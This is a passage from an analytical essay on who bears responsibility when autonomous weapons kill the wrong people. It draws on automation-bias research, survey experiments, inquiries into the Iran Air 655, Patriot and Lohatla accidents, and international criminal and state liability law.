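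BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians examining knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, so relying on the software caused some errors, but far fewer than it prevented.

Accountability depends on more than the reduction in errors. If the operator no longer catches any errors, her presence does not make the munition safer, yet an inquiry might still blame her for not stopping the strike. The army could try to keep her alert by reminding her that she is responsible, but according to BrainFacts, a similar reminder did not reduce automation bias among people who used AI to choose job candidates. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did help. The operator might similarly be shown the video and the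 vehicle's measurements alongside the label.

### Whom people blame

Few survey experiments have tested how the public assigns responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, an announcement from the Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP), describes one by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka. They examined how a weapon's autonomy affects whether people approve of a strike that harms civilians, how ethical they consider it and whom they blame for the deaths. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much of the work the human and the machine each did, and measured how much participants blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

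To learn whether autonomy itself shifts blame, researchers have to vary the weapon while keeping the harm the same. Even then, a lower blame score for the operator could mean that participants blamed the commander, the manufacturer or the state instead, or that they saw the deaths as an accident. Researchers have to ask about each of these separately, and the answers need not add up to a fixed total.

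Participants may also blame the machine. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite evidence from Noh that laypeople often treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious, and spread responsibility across the people and machines involved. This suggests that the public may not share Sparrow's view that blaming a machine makes no sense, though it does not refute that view. An army could benefit if people directed some of their anger at the munition instead of at the army's commanders. People might also blame the operator simply because she was the human closest to the strike. Some writers call an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone".

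The blame people expect to face could also affect how they act. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame their equipment when something goes wrong. The cadets in their study showed no clear sign of this, but they were shooting at figures in a film and had no reason to fear an inquiry.

To test the engineering argument directly, researchers would vary the munition's error rate as well as its autonomy, then ask participants who should answer for the same strike on a bus. If participants blamed the commander less when the munition was more reliable, they would be treating her as having taken a smaller risk. If they blamed her just as much, they might think that launching such a weapon makes her answerable for whatever it does.

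### Why people object to autonomous weapons

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes an early survey of 1,000 Americans in which Charli Carpenter found general concern about "death by algorithm". About 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Later Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch found that about 61 per cent of people across several countries opposed them. Ipsos asked only opponents for their reasons, and it asked separately about moral wrongness, lack of accountability and technical failure. In the 2020 poll, 53 per cent of opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent worried about malfunctions, or about 32 and 26 per cent of everyone polled.

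Taken at face value, these answers are a problem for the engineering argument. Better machines might satisfy people who worry about malfunctions, but more opponents gave a reason that greater accuracy does not directly address. However, Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out that such polls mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. A pacifist, for example, would oppose any munition, autonomous or not.

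In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans whether they preferred a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each participant first read one of five versions of a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either drone. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target, and in whether they said that military officers would be responsible for civilian deaths.

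When the autonomous drone had no advantage in accuracy, participants tended to prefer the remote-controlled one. When the autonomous drone had even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying a target, opinion moved quickly and significantly in its favour. Accountability was a common objection in the Ipsos poll, but the researchers found no evidence in the experiment that naming responsible officers reduced opposition. They found only limited evidence that concerns about human dignity increased it.

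Participants may have already assumed that officers would be responsible, so they learned nothing new from the sentence. They may not have believed it, which would be reasonable if they remembered that nobody was punished for the Kabul strike. Or they may care less about accountability than they tell pollsters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it gives only weak evidence that the public is indifferent to accountability.

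The evidence about accuracy is stronger and has been replicated. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a later experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher in China than elsewhere.

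These experiments gave participants the error rates as facts, but a real army has to estimate them from trials that might not resemble the next war. The public's preference for the more accurate drone therefore doesn't show that people would believe an army's claim to have one. Being told about a risk in a story is also different from seeing news footage of a burnt-out bus.

Some opposition may not depend on accuracy. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous lethal force. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

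The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. A belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was mainly related to views on fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs the technology because it is dangerous. If so, the share of people who call AI risky does not reliably indicate how many want to restrict it.

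The two sets of findings are compatible. Many people might choose the more accurate weapon if they had to pick one, while a smaller group rejects autonomous killing whatever its error rate. In a survey whose only question is whether people support autonomous weapons, members of both groups would be counted as opponents.

### Public opinion and fair blame

Public attitudes may be legally relevant. The Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite opinion polls when they argue that it supports a ban. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. If opposition falls as weapons become more accurate, as Rosendorf and colleagues think it might, arguments for a ban that rely on polls will weaken. This would not affect the argument that someone must answer for each wrongful death, which does not depend on public opinion.

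Surveys cannot determine who ought to be responsible. If most people blamed the operator for the bus strike, they might be right, or they might be blaming her because she is easy to identify. But experiments can test facts on which a fair judgement depends. Suppose researchers showed the munition's video to 100 trained operators under the same conditions. If 90 of them noticed the bus, that would be good evidence that she should have noticed it too, whereas if only ten did, she would have a strong excuse.

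Her reasons for missing it would also matter. She may never have looked at the video, which would be careless unless the army had given her too many munitions to watch. Or she may have seen something that looked like a bus and trusted the label anyway because her instructions required it. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, decisions higher up the organisation are the cause. In that case, an inquiry into the bus strike would have to question the officers who wrote her instructions.

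## What the record of accidents shows

Armed forces have held inquiries of this kind after several fatal accidents with automated weapons. Three well-documented cases involve an American cruiser in 1988, American Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and a South African anti-aircraft gun in 2007. None of these systems used machine learning, and crews operated or supervised all of them, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The records of these accidents still show what armed forces fix, and whom they hold accountable, when an automated weapon kills the wrong people.

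### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked many aircraft at once and displayed what its sensors detected, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and about seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the captain's decision to fire.

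The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct how the crew came to mistake the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The identification operator briefly received a radio code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the range at which his equipment checked for codes did not follow the aircraft automatically and stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. The airport was also a military base, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

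The airliner climbed throughout its flight, but in the last minute or so a petty officer reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. Navy medical specialists thought this might be a case of scenario fulfilment, one of the human failings that Arkin hoped robots would avoid. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

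This gives the engineering argument some support, because the crew got the altitude wrong even though the machine had it right. But the design also made their mistakes easier to make. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude, and the identification equipment was still set to pick up signals from the airport after the airliner had left. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider both features and train crews to pick out airliners among hostile aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted further work on the displays so that a captain could find vital information quickly.

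Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal to the captain's decision. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner take off toward a gunfight.

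The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had apologised and would offer compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability.

Crist and Crowe had precise data about what the adviser could have seen, but they still disagreed about how much the report had mattered and how far the pressure of combat excused him. More accurate radar would not have resolved either question. The inquiry also had a weakness unrelated to technology, which was that Fogarty worked for Central Command, the command responsible for the operation he was investigating.

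### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 in early April, killing three people.

As the Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. In the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the RAF's board of inquiry blamed this partly on very broad classification rules. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The computer applied the rules correctly, but some friendly aircraft also fit them. This resembles the bus example, in which the munition attacks any heavy vehicle with a hot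 engine.

Several other things had to go wrong. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic query and identified the aircraft as friendly, had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

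The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how its crew used it. It recommended closer airspace coordination and further research into the transponder's faults. The senior RAF commander who reviewed its work added that crews should test their transponders after take-off and get a cockpit warning whenever one fails.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarised the American investigation more simply, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

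*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Having three groups of people involved did not prevent the error. The pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told the reporter that he did not hold the operators responsible and wanted no one punished.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so a system built for heavy missile attacks was operating where almost everything in the sky was friendly. The two shootings amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but the two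 aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the eleven targets the batteries engaged.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the electronic identification system, which had performed very poorly in the war. Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board remained "puzzled" that a proper repair had never received enough support.

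That makes it harder to treat the shootings as pure bad luck. The people who set budgets and priorities had years of warnings, which gave them a better opportunity to prevent the deaths than the crews who fired with about a minute to decide and incomplete information. But investigations of a shooting naturally begin with whoever fired.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled anti-aircraft guns were firing at ground targets at South Africa's Lohatla training centre. One stopped, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the line of guns beside it. Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, told parliament that nine soldiers had died and 15 were injured (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). He said the gun had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*,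 reported eight shells in two seconds.

The military board of inquiry and the police both blamed the accident on a mechanical failure. A connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The crew had set the gun to manual mode, so it was not identifying targets and did not misidentify the soldiers. The accident is nevertheless often cited as a case of a robot that killed its operators. ITWeb reported soon afterwards that the armed forces were considering whether a software glitch was the cause.

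The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, as Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended inspecting, redesigning and retesting them before the army accepted them back.

Lekota said the government had not decided whether to act against the manufacturer, which he did not name. The police sent their file to prosecutors, who were expected to order an inquest. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. He believed the guns lacked the end-stops that should have kept them from swinging outside a safe arc. If he was right, the broken pin caused the gun to turn, but the lack of end-stops allowed it to turn so far.

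The board's full report might have settled this, but Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described opposition complaints that the government had not released it. *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition statement on Politicsweb, said the report was still unpublished under Lekota's successor and called for someone to answer for any negligence. A parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website mentions 6,000 rand for each bereaved family, for funerals and incidental costs, and 3,000 rand for the families of the injured to travel. The money did not come from public funds.

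| Case | What the system did | What the inquiry found | Repairs made or recommended | Punishment and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis tracked the airliner correctly; the crew misidentified it and fired | Human error under stress, but no culpable conduct | Better altitude display, identification equipment and training | One letter of censure, later withdrawn; compensation from the US government |
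| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software classified the aircraft as a missile; the crew fired | Eight contributory factors; no negligence by the crew | Transponder checks and warnings, airspace coordination | No charges or discipline |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot operators took the aircraft for a missile | Mistakes at two batteries and a command centre | More operator control, better identification equipment | No punishment publicly known |
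| South African gun, 2007 | Swung out of position and fired on nearby crews | Mechanical failure | Withdrawal, inspection, redesign and retesting | No decision on the manufacturer by January 2008; small payments to families |

In each case investigators found something to repair, but no publicly known punishment stood. These cases show that an inquiry can explain a failure quite thoroughly without determining who should bear the consequences, whereas the engineering argument tends to assume that finding the cause will also make responsibility clear. The lack of lasting punishment does not prove that anyone escaped deserved blame, since the people who fired on the aircraft had little time and bad information.

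Four accidents are far too few to establish how often automated weapons fail, and they are not a random sample. They became well known because the victims were airline passengers, allies or soldiers of the same army. They also don't show how often machine learning would mislabel a bus. But they were in one respect easier to investigate than a strike by such software would be, because a trained network has no comparable list of classification rules to read. British investigators could read the Patriot's rules and conclude that they were too broad.

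### Newer weapons in Libya and Ukraine

The first widely reported use of an autonomous weapon against people may have taken place in Libya in 2020. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and described the capability as "fire, forget and find".

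News reports soon described this as the first time a robot had hunted down a human on its own, but the panel did not go that far. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed while operating autonomously. It also did not make clear whether the munitions had used their autonomous mode in those attacks or merely had one. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the weapon attacked people without an operator choosing the target. Public information does not show whether a human chose the targets in Libya.

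Ukraine provides much more evidence of partial autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last stretch before impact, when a drone flies low. Terminal guidance is a response to jamming. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and locks on to it, and the software then steers the drone through the final few hundred metres even if the link fails. Because a person selects the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. It could still hit the wrong vehicle if the target passed behind a tree and the software started tracking another one.

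Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drone strikes that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures measure how reliably drones hit targets chosen by their pilots, but a munition that chooses its own target also has to distinguish a tank from a bus.

Some drones in the war may choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a powerful computer and a camera, but it seldom shows whether a person had picked the target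 before the link was lost, so for most strikes outsiders cannot tell who or what chose the target.

Failures in tests are somewhat better documented. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two unmanned boats had collided in a US Navy test off California after one of them stalled. In another incident, an unmanned boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described failed tests of systems made by the American company Anduril and problems with its loitering munitions in Ukraine. Anduril replied that such failures were a normal part of development. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Ukraine was holding off on further orders of the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, after setbacks at the front.

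Anduril's reply is partly reasonable, since tests are meant to expose faults before combat. Most of these weapons also failed to work at all, which tends to cost the army money and might lose it the battle. Such failures offer little evidence about how often a working weapon attacks the wrong people. To learn that, someone has to recover the weapon or its data, establish what it hit and publish the result, and an army at war has reasons to avoid all of this.

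Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza, are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Officers approved the targets, so a person was formally accountable for each strike, but the public record doesn't show how carefully they checked each name.

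### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling leaves no slack, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they arise from the way the system is built.

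The misleading code on the Vincennes fits this description. A console setting stayed on the airport, which military aircraft shared with airliners, and the atmosphere that day could carry radio signals unusually far. None of these conditions was dangerous alone, but together they could make an airliner look like a fighter, and the crew had no time to discover why. Engineers could make the setting follow the aircraft, as Fogarty suggested, but that would not prevent a different combination of harmless-looking conditions from misleading another crew.

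The Lohatla gun accident fits the theory of normal accidents poorly, because ten guns had sheared pins and inspections could presumably have found at least some of them. The loss of the Tornado fits partly. It had many causes, yet the British board concluded that a working transponder would have prevented it. Theorists claim that no single repair prevents normal accidents as a class, but a single repair may well have prevented a particular one.

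UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies the theory to autonomous weapons and finds several reasons for concern besides the opacity of machine learning. One is that safety competes with other aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator stop a misbehaving weapon, and may not want the weapon to be too predictable, because that would make it easier to counter.

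Adding safeguards can create new risks. A backup system adds parts that can interact unexpectedly, and it may encourage operators to take more risks. UNIDIR gives the example of autopilots, which have contributed to accidents while working correctly because pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. Human supervision also has limits, because even without automation bias, a supervisor with little information about what the machine is doing may be unable to diagnose a problem in time.

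Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, uses Perrow's theory to compare how much damage faulty weapons can do. If a person must approve each attack, a faulty weapon may hit one wrong target before someone notices and stops it. An autonomous weapon can go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition or someone regains control. If an army fields thousands of identical weapons, they could all fail in the same way. Scharre also worries about a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

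*Patriot Wars* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, treats the Patriot shootings as a warning for more autonomous systems. Scharre wrote its preface. The comparison is useful, but his argument matters much less for the munition in the bus example, which can strike only once, than for a large fleet of such munitions or an air-defence battery with missiles to spare.

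Perrow's theory is difficult to test. If a system runs for thirty years without a serious accident, the theory's defenders can say that the accident has yet to come. The theory also gives no accident rate, so an inevitable accident could happen every month or once in a century. Supporters of the engineering argument can therefore accept that accidents are inevitable and still hope to make them acceptably rare.

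The theory suggests that the last person to touch a control is often the wrong person to blame for an accident. But a government that knows accidents are inevitable can't treat each one as a surprise, so it has to defend its decision to deploy the system. Perrow argued that the inevitability of accidents made some technologies, including nuclear weapons, too dangerous to keep.

### Fields that learned from accidents

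Some complex and tightly coupled systems have become much safer. A 2024 study of airline safety by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that passengers faced about a 1 in 350,000 risk of death per boarding in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022 the risk had fallen to about 1 in 13.7 million, nearly 40 times lower. Investigators had examined crash after crash, and airlines and manufacturers had changed aircraft and procedures in response. Accountability is a separate question from this fall in the death rate, and civil aviation has its own arrangements for it.

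The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was the USS Thresher, which sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme to certify the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. It has since lost one submarine outside combat, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed the certification.

These records support what UNIDIR calls high reliability theory, the view that good design, training and management can make even hazardous technology extremely safe. They are strong evidence against the view that learning from accidents is futile. Still, an airliner flies much the same routes every day, and usually nobody is trying to make it crash. SUBSAFE protects submarines against water pressure, which stays the same after engineers strengthen a valve, whereas an enemy changes tactics in response to such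 fixes.

Learning also requires information to reach the people who can use it. The South African army did not know about the failure abroad, and years after its own accident it had not published its findings. The Pentagon knew about the Patriot's identification problem but did not fix it. Only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's report on the shootings is public, and the rest remains classified.

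Studying an accident closely may not prevent a similar one. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely. A Navy investigation released a year later faulted the captain's decision to fire. The Navy had had 36 years to apply the lessons of Flight 655, and it could use the ship's data and interview the crew and the aviators to understand the new case. An army whose autonomous munition strikes a bus beyond radio range may have only the wreckage to examine, and the enemy may control the road where it lies.

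## Who can be held liable under existing law

Even if investigators establish why the munition struck the bus, a court can't punish anyone or order compensation unless a rule covers the strike and the court has jurisdiction over the defendant. When Bo examined the question in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software. Lawyers therefore have to reason from rules written for human attackers.

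The munition cannot stand trial. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, has jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, delegations at the UN talks seem to agree that legal responsibility lies with humans. A prosecutor would still have to find a person who met the conditions for guilt.

### Intent and knowledge

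Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the court, defines the mental element of a crime as "intent and knowledge" unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander in the bus example meant to destroy armoured vehicles, so a prosecutor would have to show she knew the munition would hit civilians.

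Recklessness usually does not meet this standard, because a reckless person knows only that something may happen. Bo notes that crimes of this kind require direct intent, citing a 2008 decision by the court's judges. The judges have since interpreted "will occur" to mean virtual certainty.

Other courts have been less strict. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some war crimes. She thinks a commander could be prosecuted for recklessly sending a weapon that could not tell lawful targets from unlawful ones into a city. The outcome may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

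Suppose the commander had read in a test report that 2 in 100 launches result in wrongful strikes. She launches one munition, knowing that it poses a small risk to civilians but expecting it to hit a lawful target. The International Criminal Court would probably acquit her. A court that treated recklessness as sufficient for guilt might convict her, but only if the prosecutor showed that she consciously accepted a risk that the attack did not justify.

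Over 200 launches, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be about 98 per cent. A prosecutor might argue that she therefore knew civilians would die. Her lawyer could answer that the charge concerns one particular attack, in which the chance of a wrongful strike was 2 per cent. If the prosecutor's argument succeeded, it would be hard to limit to autonomous weapons, because any commander who orders enough shelling can be almost sure that some shells will go astray.

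A lower error rate makes a conviction even less likely, but a commander who knows when the errors occur is more likely to be convicted. If the report had warned that the munition nearly always attacks steel-plated buses, and the commander had known that one was due on the road, she would have come much closer to knowing that its passengers would die.

Some lawyers have looked for a lower standard of intent that would cover such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo considered *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm may follow and accepts that possibility. The Asser Institute's summary of the article, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, says that even this standard could be too demanding in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people know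 about the risk. Bo was writing about semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. A commander who launches a fully autonomous munition knows even less about the particular target, so she would probably be harder to convict.

An operator who watches the munition's video may also have a defence. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. If she sincerely believed the label "armoured personnel carrier", she did not know that she was letting the munition attack civilians. This holds even if her belief was careless, because Article 30 concerns what she actually knew. Automation bias would therefore make her harder to convict, as well as more likely to overlook the bus.

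### Failing to stop an attack

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) discusses almost the same case, in which an operator could have suspended the attack but did not. The post also discusses whether it matters if she failed to perceive the risk or foresaw it and let the attack continue.

Suppose the operator recognises the bus with ten seconds left and lets the munition dive. She knows that civilians will die, so the main question is whether doing nothing counts as committing the crime. The Rome Statute has no general rule that makes failing to prevent an attack a crime. If she is looking at another screen, she also doesn't know that civilians will die. Bo expects such cases to become more important because people who work with these systems will mostly supervise them.

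The strike may also not legally count as anyone's act. Bo cites Paola Gaeta, another specialist in international criminal law, who doubts that a court could always treat an attack caused by a system failure as the act of the user or commander.

Courts might respond to these difficulties by blaming whoever was closest. Bo cites research on aviation accidents showing that people continued to hold the pilot responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying.

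### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop them, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

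Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, explains why a commander can't be held responsible for an autonomous munition as she could be for a subordinate. Command responsibility requires someone else to have committed a crime, and a crime needs both an act and a mental state. The munition can carry out the act, but it has no intent or knowledge, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be liable. She also can't punish it, and she may be unable to stop it once it is out of radio range.

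Even if judges overlooked the lack of an underlying crime, they would have to decide what the commander should have known. The Yugoslav tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Human Rights Watch asks whether one weapon's unlawful strike would put a commander on notice about every weapon of the same model. It probably should if they all run identical software that doesn't change in use, because a fault in one copy is likely to exist in the others. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute may also be easier for prosecutors to meet than the tribunal's test.

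Notice is harder to establish for weapons that keep learning. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines one that has fought in the Caucasus and now accompanies American troops in Sana'a, with orders to attack sniper nests. It fires at a house that resembles nests from the earlier war and kills ten civilians. Local soldiers would have known that glare from a nearby building made the house a poor place for a sniper. Scherer argues that unless officers understood both the weapon model and what that particular weapon had learned, it would be difficult to show that any of them should have known what it would do.

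Human Rights Watch also points to the period before a commander has had any warning about a weapon's behavior. If a soldier unexpectedly murders a prisoner, a court can convict the soldier even though his commander had no reason to expect it. If an autonomous weapon does something comparable and no earlier strike has alerted the commander, there may be nobody to convict.

Article 28 still applies to crimes committed by the people who use the weapon. If the operator deliberately programmed the munition to attack buses, the operator would have committed a crime, and a commander who ignored it could be responsible for failing to act.

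### Making carelessness a crime

One way to close these gaps would be to make negligence enough for a war crime. A negligent person may not have noticed the risk, but a reasonable person in her position would have noticed it and taken more care. Geoffrey Corn, a legal scholar whose proposal Crootof discusses, would hold officials who buy a weapon responsible for failures that were foreseeable when they reviewed it. This "procurement responsibility" has the advantage of applying to people who have months to examine test results rather than seconds to watch a video.

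There are precedents for punishing negligence in war. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof also notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for some negligently committed war crimes.

She nevertheless opposes a general negligence standard. She argues that the standard would make every commander a war criminal, because fatal accidents are so common in war, and that prosecutors would either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons. She also doubts that courts could apply the standard only to autonomous weapons when negligent use of other weapons causes the same harm.

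Her objection is strongest when an officer makes a small mistake under pressure. It is weaker if the commander had all afternoon to find out whether buses used the road and never asked. The army can already punish serious neglect of duty under ordinary military law, without calling it a war crime. But it would have to prosecute its own officers, and its record after the accidents described earlier gives little reason to expect that.

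### Indiscriminate attacks and reviews of new weapons

Reliability is legally relevant mainly because of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

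Legal reviewers therefore need to know how often the munition makes errors and in what conditions. Neither article sets a maximum error rate. Bo asks whether a rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable. She also quotes Holland Michel's view that a success rate of 99.9 per cent is not good enough if an army cannot explain how its systems apply the law in the remaining cases.

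A munition that makes 2 wrongful strikes in 100 launches probably wouldn't be unlawful in all circumstances, because armies lawfully use weapons that miss more often. It could still be unlawful to use on a road where half the vehicles it flags as targets are civilian. Reviewers might therefore approve it for open desert and forbid its use near civilian traffic. Article 51 also applies to each attack, so a favourable review doesn't make every later launch lawful.

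The Protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews, so the families may never learn what the reviewers knew. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Bo also quotes Gaeta's suggestion that individual reviewers might be criminally responsible for serious violations of Article 36, if the duty applies to them as well as to the state. Courts have not yet tested this suggestion. It could matter a great deal in the case of the steel-plated bus if reviewers had approved the munition without asking how it would treat unfamiliar vehicles.

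### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible for breaking international law even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility unaffected. Under articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction such as an apology.

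Crootof argues that a state should be held responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, whether lawyers compare them to soldiers or to ordinary weapons. In the bus example, the army's officers chose the munition and launched it, so their actions should be fairly easy to attribute to the state.

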